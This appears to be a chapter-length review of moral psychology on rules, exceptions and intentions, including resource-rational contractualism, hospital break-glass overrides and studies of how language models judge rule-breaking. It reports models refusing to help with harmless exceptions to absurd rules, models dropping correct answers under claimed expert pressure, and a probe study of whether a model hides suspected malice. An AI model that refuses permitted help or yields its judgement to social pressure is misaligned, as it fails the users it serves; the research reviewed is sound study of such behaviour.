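1. Scenario variables describe facts that the agent can't choose, such as the setting and the reason for cutting.
2. Evaluation variables hold the agent's estimates, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be.
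3. Preference variables hold the verdict, which here is whether cutting is acceptable.

The program starts with the scenario, calculates the estimates and looks up the preferred verdict in a table. A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents a quick rule, such as never letting anyone cut in line at airport security, while a link through the estimates represents slower reasoning about the particular request. In a later summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that their model predicts human judgements better than standard machine-learning methods do.

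### Three grounds for an exception

The simplest reason to break a rule is that breaking it has better results. Pushing someone normally breaks a rule against hitting people, but Awad and colleagues point out that it is permissible to push someone out of the way of a speeding train.

Another way to test an exception is universalisation, or asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. An act can fail this test even if it does almost no harm by itself. Suppose that 120 customers come to the deli for lunch and that each interruption delays the line by 20 seconds. If two of them drop their spoons, letting both skip the line adds 40 seconds in all. If 60 of them want a second soda, letting them all skip it adds 20 minutes. So only the dropped spoon makes a good exception, even though a single interruption causes the same delay in both cases.

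The line-cutting study is evidence that people reason like this, since its strongest predictor was a universalisation question. It is less clear how they do it. In a deli where anyone may cut, each customer's plan depends on what the others plan to do. *How do People Universalize?* compares human judgements with simulations of such a deli, in which the customers range from those who follow quick heuristics to those who search thoroughly for a plan.

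Universalisation also depends on how we describe the act. Little would go wrong if every nurse opened records on her own ward, but patients would stop confiding in the hospital if every nurse opened records to find gossip. Both descriptions fit the nurse in case C, and a program can select the second only if it has information about her aim.

Finally, an agent may set a rule aside when the people the rule protects would agree to the exception. For example, you may take coffee from a colleague's desk if you know she wouldn't mind. If she isn't there to ask, you can work out what she would say. Psychologists call this virtual bargaining.

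In *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it with a deliberately strange story. Hank's neighbour is on holiday and can't be reached. A wealthy stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint the neighbour's house blue, but wants an answer today. Each of the 151 participants read one of three versions and chose the most acceptable thing for Hank to do.

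When the house was the neighbour's, the most popular answer was to accept and give him some of the money. Many people suggested half, and many others suggested $5,000, roughly the cost of repainting. When the house was Hank's own, people mostly said he could keep the money. In the third version, a mix-up unconnected with Hank turns the neighbour's house blue, and a stranger happens to give Hank $1 million. Participants often still wanted him to give the neighbour something, but usually just enough for repainting, and almost nobody suggested half. A bargain can explain why people suggested half in the first version, because Hank needed the neighbour's house to earn the money. Sympathy for the neighbour's loss can't explain it, because he suffers the same damage in the third version.

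In a follow-up, 24 people answered open questions about the first version. About 74% said Hank should accept, and, without being prompted, 61% of those mentioned paying the neighbour. When they imagined being the neighbour, 96% would have accepted an even split. However, only 43% said there was an ethical way for Hank to take the offer. One participant thought it wasn't ethical "but who cares it's a million dollars". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a program could learn the rule if trained on what people call ethical, and the bargain if trained on what they think Hank should do.

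A larger experiment varied both the offer and the damage, from a blue mailbox to a demolished house. One group of 360 people judged whether Hank could accept, and another 100 said how much they would want in return for having the damage done to them. Levine and colleagues modelled the probability that someone would approve as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × compensation))),

where "compensation" is an amount that would satisfy 90% of people, β raises it to allow for trouble and upset, and γ sets how sharply approval changes. Suppose that $5,000 would satisfy 90% of people for a blue front door, and β is 2. Approval is then 50% when the stranger offers $10,000, and higher if he offers more.

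People approved more when the offer was larger and less when the damage was worse. But approval seemed to stay at around 60% even for very large offers, whereas the approval this formula predicts approaches 100% as the offer grows. A substantial minority apparently thought that no amount of money gave Hank the right to decide for his neighbour.

### Rules as stored agreements

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues combine all three grounds in one theory. Contractualism is the view that morality rests on what the people affected would agree to. Ideally, those people would negotiate every decision, but this takes far too much time and effort. According to the theory, people therefore use shortcuts, and choose among them by weighing accuracy against effort.

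We can simplify a negotiation by imagining it instead of holding it, or by copying the result of an earlier one. We can also simplify what we negotiate about, by agreeing on how much weight each person's welfare should get, or on a rule that covers many cases, instead of settling a single case. A rule is then a stored agreement that saves everyone from negotiating again. It stops being useful when circumstances change so much that people would no longer agree to it.

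The theory differs from utilitarianism in what it counts as a good agreement. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. The economist John Nash proposed maximising the product of their gains instead. Giving each person five tokens produces the highest possible product, $5 × $10 = 50, although the total is only $15.

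Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn this into a formula for choosing a method of reasoning. An agent should pick the method *m* with the highest value of

E[ Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ].

xₘ is the arrangement that the method recommends, and each Δu is how much one of the N affected people gains compared with not cooperating. C measures the resources the method uses, including computation and the effort of asking people what they want. E is the average over whatever the agent is unsure about.

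Suppose a hospital assistant needs a file that belongs to an absent doctor, and only the doctor and a patient are affected. Following the access rule costs 1 and simulating a negotiation costs 6. With invented gains for the doctor and the patient, the values are:

| | Follow the rule | Simulate a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 | 3 × 3 − 6 = 3 |
| Unusual emergency | 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 | 5 × 4 − 6 = 14 |

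In the routine case, simulating a negotiation would only reproduce the rule, so the assistant should skip it. In the emergency, the simulation would produce a better arrangement, and the improvement is worth the effort. If the assistant doesn't know which case it is in, it should simulate a negotiation when the chance of an emergency is above 5/17, or about 29%.

That threshold depends on the scale used to measure gains. If we measured both people's gains on a scale with twice as many points, each product would be four times as large while the costs stayed the same, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. Nash's solution avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract a cost, so changing the scale doesn't change which arrangement is best. The formula also needs a ban on arrangements that leave people worse off, since two losses multiply to give a positive number. Levine and colleagues offer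 the formula as only one way of making the theory precise, and a designer who used it would have to choose a scale first.

### Do people change method when the stakes rise?

If the theory is right, people should rely on rules when little is at stake and think harder when a mistake would be serious. Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Resource-rational moral judgment* on 200 people and three language models that are now several generations old.

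In one story, a doctor at an urgent care centre has ten patients, and the rule is to treat them in order of arrival. The first in line never has the most severe symptoms. In the other, a stranger offers Hank money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. Wu and colleagues raised the stakes by making all the patients sicker, or by increasing the offer from $50,000 to $5 million. The table shows average acceptability ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, with the low-stakes rating first.

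| Act | People | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6, 4.0 | 7.0, 6.5 | 2.0, 2.1 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2, 5.4 | 3.4, 4.8 | 6.5, 6.3 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4, 5.9 | 7.0, 7.0 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Accept the stranger's offer | 4.4, 5.3 | 3.3, 3.8 | 3.5, 5.1 |

When the stakes were high, people found it less acceptable to keep the rule and more acceptable to break it. GPT-4's ratings mostly changed in the same way, but when Wu and colleagues asked it whom the doctor should treat first, it always named the first in line. Mixtral's ratings changed with the stakes only for accepting the stranger's offer. GPT-3.5 often refused to give a rating, and the stakes had no significant effect on the ratings it gave.

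The human results fit the theory, but they also fit someone who always weighs outcomes. A bigger offer leaves more money to share, so it strengthens the case for painting the doors however one reasons. The patient cases are better evidence, because Wu and colleagues kept the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one the same. Even so, someone might think the same gap matters more when everyone is in danger.

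Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, looked at individual participants instead of averages. About a third always followed the rule, another third always used virtual bargaining, and only the remaining third switched between them as the theory predicts. So the average can rise smoothly with the stakes even when most people never change their method.

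### Telling a language model how to decide

A designer can ask a model to switch methods even if people often don't. In a 2025 paper, Levine and colleagues gave four language models 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. They tried four prompts. One told the model to answer without guidance, one to apply the obvious rules, and one to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told it to choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

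In 120 easy stories, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to one party and cause serious harm. In 120 hard ones, it would do little harm and benefit everyone. In one hard story, a research assistant needs one number to finish an application for a $1 million grant. The number is in a restricted folder belonging to Dr Chen, a collaborator who can't be reached, but a permissions mistake lets the assistant read it. In the easy version, the assistant wants a date for a footnote, and the folder holds confidential genetic data.

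All four prompts gave nearly perfect results on the easy stories. On the hard ones, the rule prompt did badly, while the negotiation prompt again gave nearly perfect results but made the models write the most. The prompt that let the models choose fell in between. With it, they usually applied a rule in the easy stories and negotiated in the hard ones. It seemed to help most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

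However, "correct" here means that the model agreed with Levine and colleagues, who labelled the stories by what would bring mutual benefit. Since the negotiation prompt told the models to look for mutual benefit, its high score shows that they can follow the procedure but gives little evidence about whether the procedure is right. The correct answer was also to break the rule in every hard story and keep it in every easy one. A better test would include stories in which a large shared benefit tempts the agent to do something the absent person would refuse.

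The prompt also told the models to assume that their answer would set no precedent. Dr Chen might happily let the assistant read one number but still reject a policy that let any assistant read his restricted files whenever it predicted he would agree. Virtual bargaining about a single case would allow the access, while universalisation might forbid it. For software that many people use, universalisation seems the better guide, because the same model will make the same kind of decision repeatedly.

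### Objections to the theory

Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that agreement can't explain every moral judgement. People condemn some acts that have no victim, such as eating certain foods. They also object when a worker with no alternative agrees to terrible pay, even though both the worker and the employer gain. Nash's bargaining solution predicts such a deal, because someone who would suffer more if talks failed has less bargaining power.

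In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published commentaries on the theory. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that its authors understate both how much it leaves out, including judgements about animals and people not yet born, and how much rival theories explain. A designer faces the same problem of omission when choosing whom to include in a simulated negotiation, because anyone left out has no effect on the product.

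In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier object that other moral theories can be combined with limits on effort in the same way. For example, we could replace the product in the formula with a sum of everyone's welfare and still predict that people follow rules when little is at stake. This is a serious objection to the evidence from Wu and colleagues, which shows that stakes matter but doesn't show what people are trying to approximate. The stories about dividing Hank's money are more useful, because a theory that only added up benefits would not explain why so many people chose an even split.

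*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes the idea that computing capacity alone determines which method people use. Trujillo and colleagues found support for this criticism, since most of their participants stuck to one method whatever the stakes. The trolley problem also supports it, because many people refuse to push a man to his death even to save five others.

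Other critics want to extend the theory. Radkani and Saxe suggest in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism* that people also save effort by letting a legitimate representative decide for them. A hospital assistant could do this by asking the doctor on duty, which would often be safer and take less effort than imagining what everyone would say. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield argue in *The third axis* that the theory starts too late, because people need to find reliable partners before they can make effective agreements.

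In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limits and use them to revise it.

### What is left for intention?

The formula has no term for what an agent is trying to do. Two nurses who open the same record with the same effects on everyone get the same score, even if one was looking for gossip. Levine, Chater and colleagues discuss intention, but they list it among the features of acts that moral rules refer to, along with whether a harm was a means or a side effect.

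People can still agree to a rule that depends on intention. In the 2025 paper, Levine and colleagues discuss a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car bringing medical staff to an emergency may be allowed in, while an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend may not be. The people who agreed to the sign wanted to keep the road clear for emergencies, so whether a driver may enter depends on why they are there. Patients would probably agree to a similar rule about their records, and the nurse in case C would break it.

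An agent's aims also affect whether others would make an agreement with it at all. A patient who would let a nurse look up his allergies would refuse if he knew she planned to sell the information. This is close to Kuhlmeier and Dunfield's point about reliable partners, and to Scanlon's point that aims help us predict what will follow.

The case is harder when the bad aim changes nothing. Suppose Hank hates his neighbour and paints the house partly to annoy him, but hands over half the money as any decent person would. The neighbour gets everything he would have bargained for. The theory seems to imply that Hank may paint the house, though we would think less of him.

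Aims cause a more practical problem when the agent only imagines the negotiation. Hank stands to make a fortune if he decides that his neighbour would agree, and a research assistant whose task is to finish a grant application has a similar reason to decide that Dr Chen would. Either could be wrong without being dishonest. The absent person can't correct the mistake without knowing about it, so an agent that breaks a rule because it thinks someone would agree should at least report what it did.

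### Breaking the glass

Hospitals already have a procedure, called break-glass access, that combines an immediate exception with a later report. A nurse who is not authorised to see a patient's record can tell the computer that there is an emergency and give a reason. The computer opens the record at once, logs what she did and flags it for review. In the United States, HIPAA's security rules require hospitals to have a procedure for getting electronic records in an emergency.

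An ordinary defeasible rule applies until someone establishes that there is an emergency. Break-glass access lets the nurse in as soon as she says there is one, and the hospital checks her purpose afterwards, when a delay can no longer hurt the patient. The nurse in case B gets the record in time and can later cite the patient's condition as her reason. The nurse in case D can get in too, but she has to invent an emergency and hope that nobody looks at the patient's chart. The nurse in case C is already authorised, so the review doesn't cover her.

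The override procedure depends on people using it rarely. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital records system in 2006 and found that staff used the override so often and so widely that it was hardly an exception. Many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or came from a ready-made list, and the log was large, so it was impractical to look for misuse.

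The review becomes ineffective when staff use the override too often. If a privacy officer can check 50 overrides a month and staff use 60, a dishonest nurse's override has an 83% chance of being checked. If staff use 5,000, the chance is 1%. Staff who see that few overrides are checked then have less reason to save the override for emergencies, which makes the backlog worse.

Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the informative reasons in the log to identify the access people regularly need and grant it in a more structured way. For example, if nurses keep overriding the rule because patients have moved to their ward, the hospital can authorise them when the patient moves, which leaves fewer overrides to review. A hospital that gave a software assistant the same override would also need to limit how often the assistant could use it, because software can open records much faster than anyone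 can check the reasons.

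## How do language models weigh intentions and rules?

A hospital that can't read thousands of override reasons a month might give them to a language model and ask which nurses did wrong. Programs such as AUDIT and HERA apply each test with a separate procedure, so anyone can check how much each one counted. A language model has no separate procedures to inspect, so researchers estimate how much the rule and the nurse's aim affected its answer by changing one part of the story and seeing whether the answer changes, or by examining the numbers the model computes while producing the answer.

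Early work tested language models on rules and intentions separately. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) built MoralExceptQA, a set of questions about whether someone may break a familiar rule, such as the one against cutting in line. In their paper, *When to Make Exceptions*, the models of the time often failed to apply these rules flexibly. Levine and colleagues (2025) found that newer models do much better on similar stories when a prompt tells them how to reason. For *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had a language model write dilemmas that varied, among other things, whether a harm was a means or a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2, like the human participants, judged the harm less permissible and more intended when it was a means.

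### Do models keep to the rule?

Language models usually follow a moral rule if the story gives them little reason to break it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. Each model answered each dilemma 60 times, with the wording and the order of the options varied. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking option was below one half.

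Sauter and Schirmer then added context that spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into family. Nearly every model became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A model that broke a rule 20% of the time without this context would typically break it 25% to 35% of the time with it, so it would still usually follow the rule. The models that initially followed the rules most consistently shifted about as much as the others.

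All three kinds of context favoured breaking the rule, so the result doesn't mean that any extra detail makes models more lenient. Sauter and Schirmer didn't test irrelevant details, so it's unclear how much of the shift came simply from making the story longer. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, answers shifted in the same direction, but family ties had the largest effect (12 points) and spelled-out benefits the smallest (8 points). For most of the models, the benefits had the largest effect.

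The models included Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to context than their predecessors, while newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek were more sensitive. A hospital that upgrades its model therefore can't assume that the new one will give the same verdicts on cases like B.

A model can also appear to respect rules because it is biased towards inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models are more biased towards inaction than people are, and that their decisions can change depending on which option "yes" stands for. Following a rule often means doing nothing, as when someone refuses to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer's varied wording should remove most of the yes-or-no bias, but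 it can't separate respect for the rule from a bias towards inaction. A better test would include rules that require someone to act, such as a duty to report a breach.

Models seem especially strict about law. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares two models with human judges on a dispute over which state's law governs an accident. Both models followed the law every time, whether it was a firm rule or a flexible standard. Human judges sometimes reached the other answer, although the paper argues that the flexible standard may have allowed it. Strictness is a problem when the rule is bad. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users get round rules that are unjust or absurd. In one test case, a parent wants to bring a child's motorised wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles. Bringing it in would break the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose.

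### Probing and steering

These experiments show what changes a model's answer, but not how the model represents a rule. To study that, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and represents each word or piece of a word with 3,584 numbers per layer.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to predict something about the prompt. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the probe predicts well on new prompts, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it matters. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations *h*,

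h → h + αv,

where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength of the push, and checks whether the answer changes.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used both methods on three models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt asked whether an action was acceptable, given either a social rule or the action's effects on the people involved. Shi fitted one probe to tell these two framings apart and another to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. In Qwen, positions along the framing probe's direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. Positions along the verdict probe's direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. The other two models gave similar results. So the models represent the framing largely separately from the verdict, rather than representing a question about a rule as just a stricter kind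 of question.

Steering Qwen along the framing direction also changed its answers. For questions about rules, it raised the log ratio of "acceptable" to "unacceptable" answers by 2.0 when the action was acceptable and by 2.9 when it wasn't. These effects are large, at 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. A shift of 2.0 would raise a 10% chance of answering "acceptable" to about 45%.

It is less clear that the direction has much to do with moral reasoning. The framing probe made no errors on questions built from the same templates as its training data. On 32 questions with new wording, it got 19 right, while guessing would get about 16 and a simple keyword search got 24. In one set of prompts where both framings began with nearly the same words, the probe's accuracy fell to 52%. The direction also didn't predict which style of reasoning a model used when the question suggested neither.

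Shi's most interesting result comes from ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the consequences gave opposite answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers about rules from four to seven, while the number about consequences stayed at eight. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed both numbers. But Shi also suggests that Qwen may have been too confident about the consequence questions to change its answers, in which case a general push could produce the same pattern. Ten questions on each side are too few to tell which explanation is right.

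### Are models' judgements of intention like ours?

Models can show the same side-effect effect as the people who judged Knobe's chairman. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave models 40 stories with a bad side effect and 40 with a good one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths. Finetuning is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for bad side effects than for good ones, before and after finetuning.

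| Model | Gap before finetuning | Gap after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people read 20 of the stories, and their gap was 3.15. Only the two larger Gemma models had a wider gap than people, although Raimondi and colleagues write that models often amplify human biases. The Llama and Mistral models had about half the human gap.

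They also conclude that finetuning creates the bias. That may be right, but a model that hasn't been finetuned often follows instructions poorly, so its similar ratings for good and bad side effects could mean that it wasn't really answering the question. The effect also isn't clearly a mistake if Holton's explanation of it in people is right.

Raimondi and colleagues almost eliminated the gap by replacing the activations at a single layer with those of the model before finetuning. Those activations carry forward everything the earlier layers computed, so the procedure in effect replaces the whole first part of the model, although they describe it as a targeted repair. The result shows that the later layers don't produce the bias without the finetuned earlier ones, but it doesn't show that the bias is located in one layer.

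*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) looks directly at how models judge aims. It uses a story about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did on a six-point scale, and his self-interest about one point lower. It also rated his wish to harm the colleague lower than people did. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, all released in 2026, differed from people in the same directions on these three motives.

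Perhaps a model suspects malice and has learned not to mention it. To check, Wu and Shi trained probes on short texts that stated people's motives and compared the probes' readings with the ratings Gemma gave. They put both on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. These are the results when Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside his clinic:

| Motive | Internal reading | Gemma's rating |
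|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Harming the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and malice, the readings roughly match Gemma's ratings, so Gemma doesn't seem to represent these motives more strongly than its ratings show. Its ratings of duty and concern for others are well above the readings. This evidence is stronger than a probe alone would give, because the readings rose when the story stated a motive outright, and because steering Gemma along a hostile direction raised its ratings of both self-interest and malice to the human level.

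Wu and Shi also asked Gemma to explain in its own words why an insurance employee had acted as he did when his colleagues misled customers. People mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 9% to 16% of answers, while Gemma did so in at most 1%. When a sentence was added that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a wish in 55% to 93% of answers. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

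People also presume good intentions, but apparently not as strongly as these models. The human answers aren't a correct standard, since a fictional whistleblower has no real motive to discover. A model like this would probably clear the nurse in case C unless the log contained some hint of gossip. But many people admire whistleblowers, so models may be less generous to a nurse who looks up a celebrity.

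### Accidents, attempts and harmful means

To judge an accident, a model has to consider what the agent knew. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows and chooses that one, and a soldier who also knows carries out the strike. The models assigned each man a level of blame, from none to high.

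The models agreed with human labels only in part, and larger models agreed more. Probes could recover some of the factors that the stories varied, such as whether someone knew, acted freely or had a duty to prevent the harm. Steering the models along the directions the probes found changed their verdicts in the way that psychological theory predicts. Two experts supplied the human labels, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both agreed, so the test leaves out the cases that people find hardest. Every story ends in harm, so the test also doesn't cover failed attempts.

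Models may excuse ignorance more than people do. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged his health through a habit such as drinking or smoking. When that patient couldn't have known the risks, the models reduced his responsibility more than people did. When the stories didn't vary what he knew, models and people rated his responsibility for the habit almost identically, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. If a hospital asked a model only how responsible a nurse was, it would learn little about what penalty the model would recommend.

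Carelessness falls between an accident and a deliberate wrong. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) finds that models, like ordinary people, judge negligence more by what others usually do than by whether a precaution was worth its cost. So if most nurses skip the check on the patient's name, a model might excuse the nurse who mistyped a number, even though the check takes two seconds.

The evidence on harm as a means has improved less since 2024 than one might expect. In *CORDA* (2026), models given an explicit ranking of principles follow it more readily when it requires switching a trolley's track than when it requires killing a patient for his organs. The transplant uses the victim as a means, but it also requires more direct violence, and *CORDA* attributes the difference to safety training that makes models avoid anything that looks like harm. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral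 Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses separate variables for physical force and harm as a means, which is the right way to distinguish these explanations.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models split over the pushing case, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the traditional objection that pushing the man would use him as a mere means. Such an explanation is weak evidence about what produced the verdict, because the case appears in many philosophy texts, usually with that objection.

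### When a few words reverse the meaning

If models learned their verdicts from familiar stories, they should misjudge a story when a small change reverses its meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this by rewording 30 short descriptions of behaviour. They asked 374 people and four models to rate how ethical each one was, from −4 to 4. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original wording, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording.

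People's ratings moved by 2.2 points on average. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.4, GPT-3.5's by 0.8, Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.2 and those of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, by 1.3. Schröder and colleagues weren't studying intentions and rules in particular, but some of their changes affect mainly one or the other:

| Change to the story | What changes | People | GPT-4o-mini |
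|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | Aim | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Finds a briefcase and looks for its owner → for its key | Aim | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| To win a marathon, takes a shortcut → runs | Rule-breaking | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Copies a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | Rule-breaking | −2.2 → −1.3 | −3.8 → −2.4 |

GPT-4o-mini missed both changes of aim and one of the two changes in rule-breaking. Four items are too few to show that it is worse at one test than the other, but they do show that a model can match people on familiar cases without using the detail that matters. A model that treated looking for a briefcase's key the same as looking for its owner would have trouble with the nurses in cases A and C.

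All four models are old, and newer ones may well notice a single changed word. Some of the new sentences are also odd, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, so people may have been unsure how to rate them. The method is still good, and anyone choosing a model as a judge could repeat it in an afternoon.

Models can also change a verdict when they shouldn't. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that retelling a dispute from another point of view changes whom models blame. They blame a narrator more if she criticises herself, and can respond sceptically if she justifies herself. So when models judge reasons for overriding a rule, they could blame an honest nurse who apologises for breaking it more than one who states the facts.

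Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told models that experts or most people favoured one answer to a moral question. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, abandoned 37% of their correct answers under misleading pressure and corrected 37% of their wrong ones under helpful pressure. On factual questions, helpful pressure worked better. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But the moral questions had two options, and the models' first answers were right only 50% of the time. If a model's own view has no relation to the answer key, pressure towards the key can't convince it more than pressure away from it. The study does show that a claim of expert support often changes a model's verdict.

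### Have the critics been too harsh?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that some pessimism about models' moral reasoning comes from badly designed tests. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should make. Strong models' answers had covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write such lists themselves, as the philosophers had. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points and added many others.

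They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those points, the average score of 13 models rose from 71% to 89%.

This is a fair criticism of the benchmark. A model that omits a point from one essay may still know it, and no human had done the essay task for comparison. But broader points are easier to cover, so some increase was inevitable. Listing points may also be too easy to reveal much about judgement. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, nearly as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model could do well on them and still be misled by irrelevant framing.

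Their result is compatible with those of Schröder and colleagues. A model may list both aims and rules as relevant when asked, but fail to detect that the aim has changed in the case it is judging.

### A test with the four nurses

The direct way to measure how a model weighs the two tests is to vary the aim and the rule-breaking independently and keep everything else the same. Cases A to D nearly do this, but case B also contains an emergency. If a model approved equally of the nurses in A and B, we couldn't tell whether it was ignoring the rule or accepting the emergency as an exception. The test therefore needs eight stories:

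| Aim and situation | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| To treat, no emergency | A | New |
| To treat, emergency | New | B |
| To find gossip, no emergency | C | D |
| To find gossip, emergency | New | New |

Suppose a model rates permissibility from 0 to 10 and, in the stories without an emergency, gives 9 to the nurse in A, 6 to the unauthorised nurse who wants to treat a patient, 4 to the nurse in C and 3 to the nurse in D. On average, a bad aim lowers the rating by (9 + 6)/2 − (4 + 3)/2 = 4 points, and breaking the rule lowers it by (9 + 4)/2 − (6 + 3)/2 = 2 points. But breaking the rule lowers the well-meaning nurse's rating by 3 points and the gossip's by only 1, so no weighted sum with fixed weights would reproduce these ratings.

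The model should answer separate questions about whether the nurse broke the rule, whether she was allowed to open the record, how much she is to blame, and what she was trying to do. Each question needs a new conversation so that one answer doesn't influence the next. Half the stories should state her aim and half should only hint at it, since a model could weigh aims well but be bad at detecting them. People should judge the same stories for comparison.

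Nobody appears to have published exactly this test for language models, though several studies come close. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments that separately vary whether someone breaks a rule's wording and whether they defeat its purpose. For example, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and visitors arrive in dirty boots, in brand-new shoes, with clean bare feet or with filthy ones. Earlier work had found that models' verdicts on such cases correlate very highly with people's. But the visitor's own aim never changes in these cases. Yu and colleagues vary intention and obligation, but they define intention as acting deliberately. By that definition, the nurses in A and C have the same intention, because both meant to open the record.

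The test would cost little to run, so a hospital could repeat it whenever its supplier released a new model. Eight stories with both ways of presenting the aim, four questions and 60 repetitions come to 3,840 short answers per model.

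## Can an artificial agent be judged by its own intentions?

A hospital board that wants to judge a software assistant by its intentions first needs to know what it would mean for software to intend something. The board can't simply ask the assistant what it intended, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything it has done.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by what an agent would do, so they don't have to decide whether it has a mind. They build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition and keep its central idea, that an agent intended an outcome if another act would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

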